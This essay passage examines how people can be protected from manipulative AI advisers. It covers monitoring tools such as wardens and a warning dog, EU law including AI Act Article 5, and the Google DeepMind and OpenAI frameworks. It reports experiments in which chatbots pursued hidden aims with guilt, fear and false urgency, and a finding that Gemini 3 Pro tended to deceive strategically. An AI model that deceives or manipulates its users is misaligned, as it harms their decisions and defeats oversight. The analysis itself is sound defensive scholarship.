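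The warden cut the success rate of the steering from 65.4% to 30.4%, although it was a weaker model than the one it was watching. In simulations where language models replaced the human participants, a warden no more capable than the model it protected cut the rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. The success of weaker wardens is more than Christiano's argument requires, since he assumed that the two sides would be equally matched. But in most of the decisions people made, the candidates' profiles or the funds' odds and fees were enough to work out the better choice. A weak warden can help with such decisions much more easily than with an argument that nobody can check.

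The warden also made people reject good advice. When the AI had no hidden goal, people made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with the warden than without it. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, and a share *q* of advisers have a hidden goal, the warden prevents as many bad decisions as it causes when

35.0 × q = 8.6 × (1 − q)

which gives a *q* of about 20%. That is far better than blanket suspicion, which in the quiz example helped only when the chatbot was wrong more than half the time. It is still a high share for ordinary life, though the calculation is slightly unfair to the warden. When a coding assistant asked for justified access to a folder, for example, people with a warden often offered it just the files it needed, which is hardly a mistake.

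Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a browser tool in which an animated dog warns users about manipulative messages. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them or favoured certain brands. Warnings that appeared at the moment of manipulation reduced the rate at which people followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Neither briefing people beforehand nor showing warnings that required a written response had a clear effect, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

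Yet 80% of the participants never marked any manipulative message as manipulative, and those who received the successful warnings were no better at noticing manipulation than the rest. They may have become more cautious in general, or they may just have done what the dog suggested, in which case the tool protected them by giving them another authority to follow. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that a monitor that makes mistakes can turn people away from accurate information, and a dishonest one could presumably do so deliberately. People might not be on their guard against a dishonest monitor, since participants in the warden experiment rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5.

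Getting a second opinion is a familiar defence, which house buyers use when they hire a surveyor. The new difficulty would be that no human could give the opinion, so it would have to come from another AI. It might also settle less than people hope. *Powerful misaligned AIs* considers what the politician would do if two AIs she trusted equally accused each other of misleading her. She might see through the lie, but she might also stop trusting both, side with one for no good reason, or put the dispute down to a glitch.

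An honest AI examiner could help the listener because confirming a flaw is much easier than finding one. If it identified which of the ten million steps was wrong, she could check that step herself in a minute without trusting either machine. But if it reported no flaws, she would have nothing to check and would have to trust it. House buyers are in much the same position when a surveyor reports no defects, and they rely on his qualifications and on being able to sue him if he missed a serious one.

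## Protection that does not depend on the individual

A house buyer who can sue her surveyor has some protection even if she knows nothing about damp, because the risk of being sued gives him a reason to look carefully. The argument that the same defences work against humans and AI leaves out this kind of protection. Its third premise covers only skills, as if critical thinking were what keeps people safe from human manipulators today.

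### Rules that do the checking

Someone who buys a mattress online has probably not investigated the maker's claims about back pain. The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices forbids the maker to mislead her by stating falsehoods or leaving out information she needs. The rule on omissions also covers the selective use of evidence. Courts and regulators can demand evidence for the maker's factual claims, so one official with a laboratory report can check what thousands of buyers would otherwise have to check separately.

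Other rules protect buyers after a seller has persuaded them, even if they never noticed a trick. People in the EU generally have 14 days to cancel an online or doorstep purchase without giving a reason, and American federal rules allow three business days for many doorstep sales. An invented deadline does much less harm if the buyer can cancel the following week. Cancellation rights would also help against chatbots, especially since much of a chatbot's influence fades within a month, but they cannot undo a vote.

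Some rules change the persuader's incentives. Since the end of 2012, Britain has barred financial advisers from taking commission on new investments that they recommend to ordinary customers. Before that, an adviser could earn more by recommending whichever product paid him the highest commission. Customers are now better protected from such steering, whether or not they think to question the advice.

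Courts provide the most protection of this kind. No legal system relies on jurors being excellent judges of an argument, though some are. An opposing lawyer studies the other side's case for weeks and questions its witnesses, a judge keeps out evidence that is likely to mislead, and a witness who lies can go to prison. The mother in the tutoring example needed someone arguing the other side who had searched as thoroughly as the persuader. Courts try to guarantee such an opponent, and in serious criminal cases the state will often pay for a lawyer if the defendant can't. The arrangement works badly when one side can afford far more research than the other.

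The sameness claim could therefore be true without supporting the advice people usually draw from it. If rules and institutions provide much of our protection against human manipulators, using the same defences against AI means applying those rules to AI as well as teaching critical thinking. It is hard to measure how much critical thinking contributes, because nobody can remove a country's consumer law to see how people would manage without it. The rules also miss a good deal, including misleading marketing of the painkiller Vioxx.

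Some of these protections already cover machines. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares for people travelling after a death in the family, and it wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after his trip. He took the airline to a Canadian tribunal, where the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to compensate him, much as it would have done if a clerk had made the mistake.

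Politics is an exception, because democracies deliberately leave much more of the judgement to voters. Britain's advertising code doesn't apply to advertisements whose main purpose is to influence voters in an election or referendum, so a party can make claims that a commercial advertiser couldn't. Voters rely instead on rival parties and reporters to expose false claims, but these critics can't answer an argument that a chatbot makes in private. Most of the experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions, so they test people where the law protects them least.

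### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, explains that several conditions must all hold:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, brings it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
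3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition also requires that people have made a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Act's preamble, in *AI Act Documents*, gives serious effects on health or financial interests as examples of significant harm.

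Much of this comes from rules for humans. The 2005 directive defines the distortion of consumers' behaviour in almost the same words as the third condition. The ban on subliminal techniques is older still. The European Audiovisual Observatory points out that EU media law already prohibits them in advertising. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act give images flashed too quickly for viewers to notice as an example of these techniques.

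Article 5 extends protection from what people buy, which consumer law already covers, to any decision they make. It applies both to the company that supplies the system and to the one that uses it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers broadened the original proposal, which mentioned only subliminal techniques, and the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. Regulators therefore don't have to settle whether a chatbot can have intentions. However, the word "purposefully" in the second condition complicates this, and courts may have to decide what it adds.

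The new ban is weaker than the old one in one respect, because it requires significant harm. A chatbot that tricks someone into buying an overpriced kettle breaks consumer law, because she wouldn't otherwise have bought it. It probably doesn't breach Article 5, because overpaying for a kettle isn't a significant harm. The man who quits his job after a chatbot calls his restaurant plan brilliant may well suffer significant harm, but a regulator would still have to show that reflexive flattery is a manipulative technique. The woman whose writing assistant nudges her towards a housing scheme couldn't point to any loss.

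*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also warns that many small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. Shifting a million people's opinions by a few points could decide a referendum, but it would be hard to prove that a chatbot caused the shift, that its technique was manipulative and that the result was a significant harm.

### Telling people who is talking, and who is paying

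By contrast, Article 50 of the AI Act has, since 2 August 2026, required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". That phrase also comes from consumer law, where it describes the average consumer.

The closest older rule requires advertisements to be recognisable as advertisements. But an advertisement's label reveals its purpose, which an AI label does not, and in the British experiment only disclosing the purpose reduced persuasion. Article 50 does address a problem that hardly arose before, which is that people may not know whether they are dealing with a human. It helps someone who might otherwise fall in love with a program or mistake one for a neighbour, but it does little for someone who knows she is using a chatbot and doesn't know its purpose.

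The EU's rules on political advertising, which took effect in October 2025, come closer to what worked in the experiment. Each political advertisement must carry a label stating that it is political, who paid for it, which election or vote it concerns, and whether the sponsor targeted it at particular people. A fuller notice must give details such as the amount spent. These duties extend a long-standing requirement in many countries that election leaflets name the person responsible for them.

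The rules cover messages spread by any means, so they would probably apply if a party paid for a chatbot to argue its case. The party would have to disclose that it was the sponsor, but not what it had instructed the chatbot to do.

The restrictions on targeting are stricter than any that applied to leaflets. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to use their personal data to target them online, and may not profile them by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or political opinions. These restrictions may be worth having for privacy, but they look less important as a defence against persuasion, because personalisation made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

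### How two developers classify the risk

The politician with the untrustworthy AI adviser needed somebody to test it before she used it. Societies require human advisers such as doctors and lawyers to pass examinations. AI developers do most of the testing of their systems themselves, and two of the largest have classified manipulation differently from each other.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets a threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" where the stakes are high, with severe harm as a likely result. The company calls this threshold exploratory. It recommends protecting such a model against theft as strongly as one that could help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, but less strongly than one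 that could speed up AI research, on the grounds that the harm would develop more slowly and that "social defenses" against large-scale misuse are viable.

That second reason resembles the sufficiency claim, but it concerns societies rather than individuals. The framework doesn't specify which defences are involved. If the defence is the alertness of ordinary users, the experiments on false claims and flattery give little reason to rely on it. The reason is more plausible if the defences are courts, regulators, journalists and social media companies, but it then depends on whether those institutions can see what a chatbot tells people.

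*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran to develop its tests. The 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India. About two-thirds discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, and the rest read cards also slanted towards one side. In the investment task, people divided an imaginary $1,000 or its equivalent between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their choice.

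The model always had a hidden aim. For half the people who talked to it, the researchers also told it to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. For the other half, they told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it had been told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it hadn't.

Yet both versions changed people's minds on public policy more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. On investments, telling the model to manipulate made it better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but not detectably better at reversing their views or getting them to stake money. On supplements, only the model told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on almost every measure,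 so a test on British volunteers may not show what a model could do elsewhere.

The policy result matters for Article 5, which targets techniques. It fits the earlier finding that facts and evidence persuade people better than psychological methods. A law that removed guilt, fear and false urgency from political chatbots might leave them almost as persuasive as before. That would not be a problem if their facts were true and fairly chosen, but the law would offer little protection against a misleading selection of facts. Hiding an aim is arguably a deceptive technique in itself, in which case the ban might cover both versions of the model.

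Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran a smaller test with 610 British participants. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model influenced people more than written cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor did, and concluded that it was well short of the threshold. The comparison with cards shows what a conversation adds to reading, but the claim that defences against human persuaders are enough depends on whether the model manipulates people better than a good salesman does, which this comparison doesn't show.

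The politician would learn little from either study, because both concern people who misuse a model in a single conversation, and she was worried about an adviser with its own aims that she had trusted for months. Closer to her problem is another result in the same report, where outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind judged that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not yet good enough at hiding what it did or at understanding its own situation. That may well have been right, but the reason stops applying as models improve. The company was also judging its own product. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the 2026 version, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

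OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), by contrast, dropped persuasion from the risks the company tracks. The first version of these safety rules had included it along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. The revised rules cover only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk must also be plausible, measurable, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

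OpenAI didn't explain which of these tests persuasion fails. Persuasion could easily pass the "net new" test, because OpenAI's definition includes things that people could already do, if AI lets them do those things on a new scale or at a new cost. "Net new" is therefore a broader category than "distinct threat", though the two sound similar. Persuasion is more likely to fail the last test, since changing many people's minds takes time and people can change their minds back.

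OpenAI said that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that it would continue to forbid political campaigning with its products and to investigate covert influence operations. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was worried only about "mundane and reversible" persuasion and that the danger would not remain mundane and reversible. His objection is strongest for a persuader that could talk people out of correcting their mistake, as the politician's adviser might.

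Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026, when the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed it as one of four "systemic" risks. The category includes election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI (2026) explained that the new framework sets out how its practices meet Californian and European requirements, while its older framework remains the basis for its own approach. The older framework does not include manipulation. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models names the same four systemic risks as the new framework, which suggests that OpenAI restored manipulation to its listed risks because of the law.

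Listing manipulation as a risk has changed less than one might hope. OpenAI defines levels of danger for the other three risks but none for manipulation, and prefers monitoring how people use a model after release to testing its persuasiveness beforehand. A sensible reason for this is that an influence operation depends on what its operators do with thousands of messages, which a test of one conversation won't reveal, and OpenAI has caught several operations by watching its own users. But it can't watch anyone who downloads another company's model, as IntelEye did. In August the company announced that it was also revising the older framework, for reasons that concerned cyberattacks and not persuasion (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

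A company's classification is also a poor guide to how its models behave. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* tested whether models would try to talk people into harmful beliefs or acts. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried when the topic was uncontroversially harmful, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro did worse than earlier Gemini models. Google, the company with a formal threshold for manipulation, thus had the more willing model. These results measure how readily a model complies, not how well it persuades, but a refusal protects people however easily they would have been persuaded.

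### What the rules cost

Rules against manipulation can also discourage honest persuasion. Google and Meta both stopped selling political advertisements in the EU in response to the new advertising rules, citing legal uncertainty. A party with famous leaders can manage without these advertisements, but a new party with an honest message may have lost a cheap way to reach voters. Article 5 is less likely to have this effect. The Act's preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves manipulative, and the harm condition, though it weakens the ban, excludes most everyday persuasion, such as a charity's appeal or a doctor's advice to stop smoking.

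Compulsory disclosure could also weaken good advice, such as a health service's case for vaccination. A rule could require more disclosure from those who profit or seek votes, but somebody would have to decide who belongs in those groups, and operators would have a reason to avoid being included.

Disclosure also depends on deployers telling the truth. Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, the maximum for breaking Article 5, give a large company a strong reason to comply, but they don't deter an anonymous operator with a downloaded model and a thousand false accounts. If all honest deployers label their chatbots, users may also assume that an unlabelled account belongs to a person with no agenda. Laws against misleading advertising have always had similar problems. They restrain established businesses much better than swindlers, and the police catch some swindlers only after people have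 lost their money. These laws still help, because most people do most of their business with firms that have something to lose.

The most serious objection to requiring chatbots to be accurate and impartial, a natural way to stop them from misleading people, is that it would give power to whoever decided what was accurate. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and showed "ideological neutrality", and his officials had to work out what this meant. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The same control that could stop a model from spreading falsehoods about vaccines could also stop it from repeating a true story about a minister. Leaving the decision to companies would give them the same power.

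Court procedure offers a partial solution to this problem. Its rules mainly ensure that each side's lawyers can see what the other is relying on and reply to it. A judge can exclude some evidence, but no official certifies the truth of each side's case before the jury hears it. The EU's political advertising rules also help opponents see what they need to answer, by providing for a public archive of online political advertisements that rivals and journalists can search. Lawmakers could require campaigns to deposit their chatbots' instructions in such an archive. Critics still couldn't read anyone's private conversation, but they could give the same instructions to the same model, see what arguments it produces, and answer them in public.
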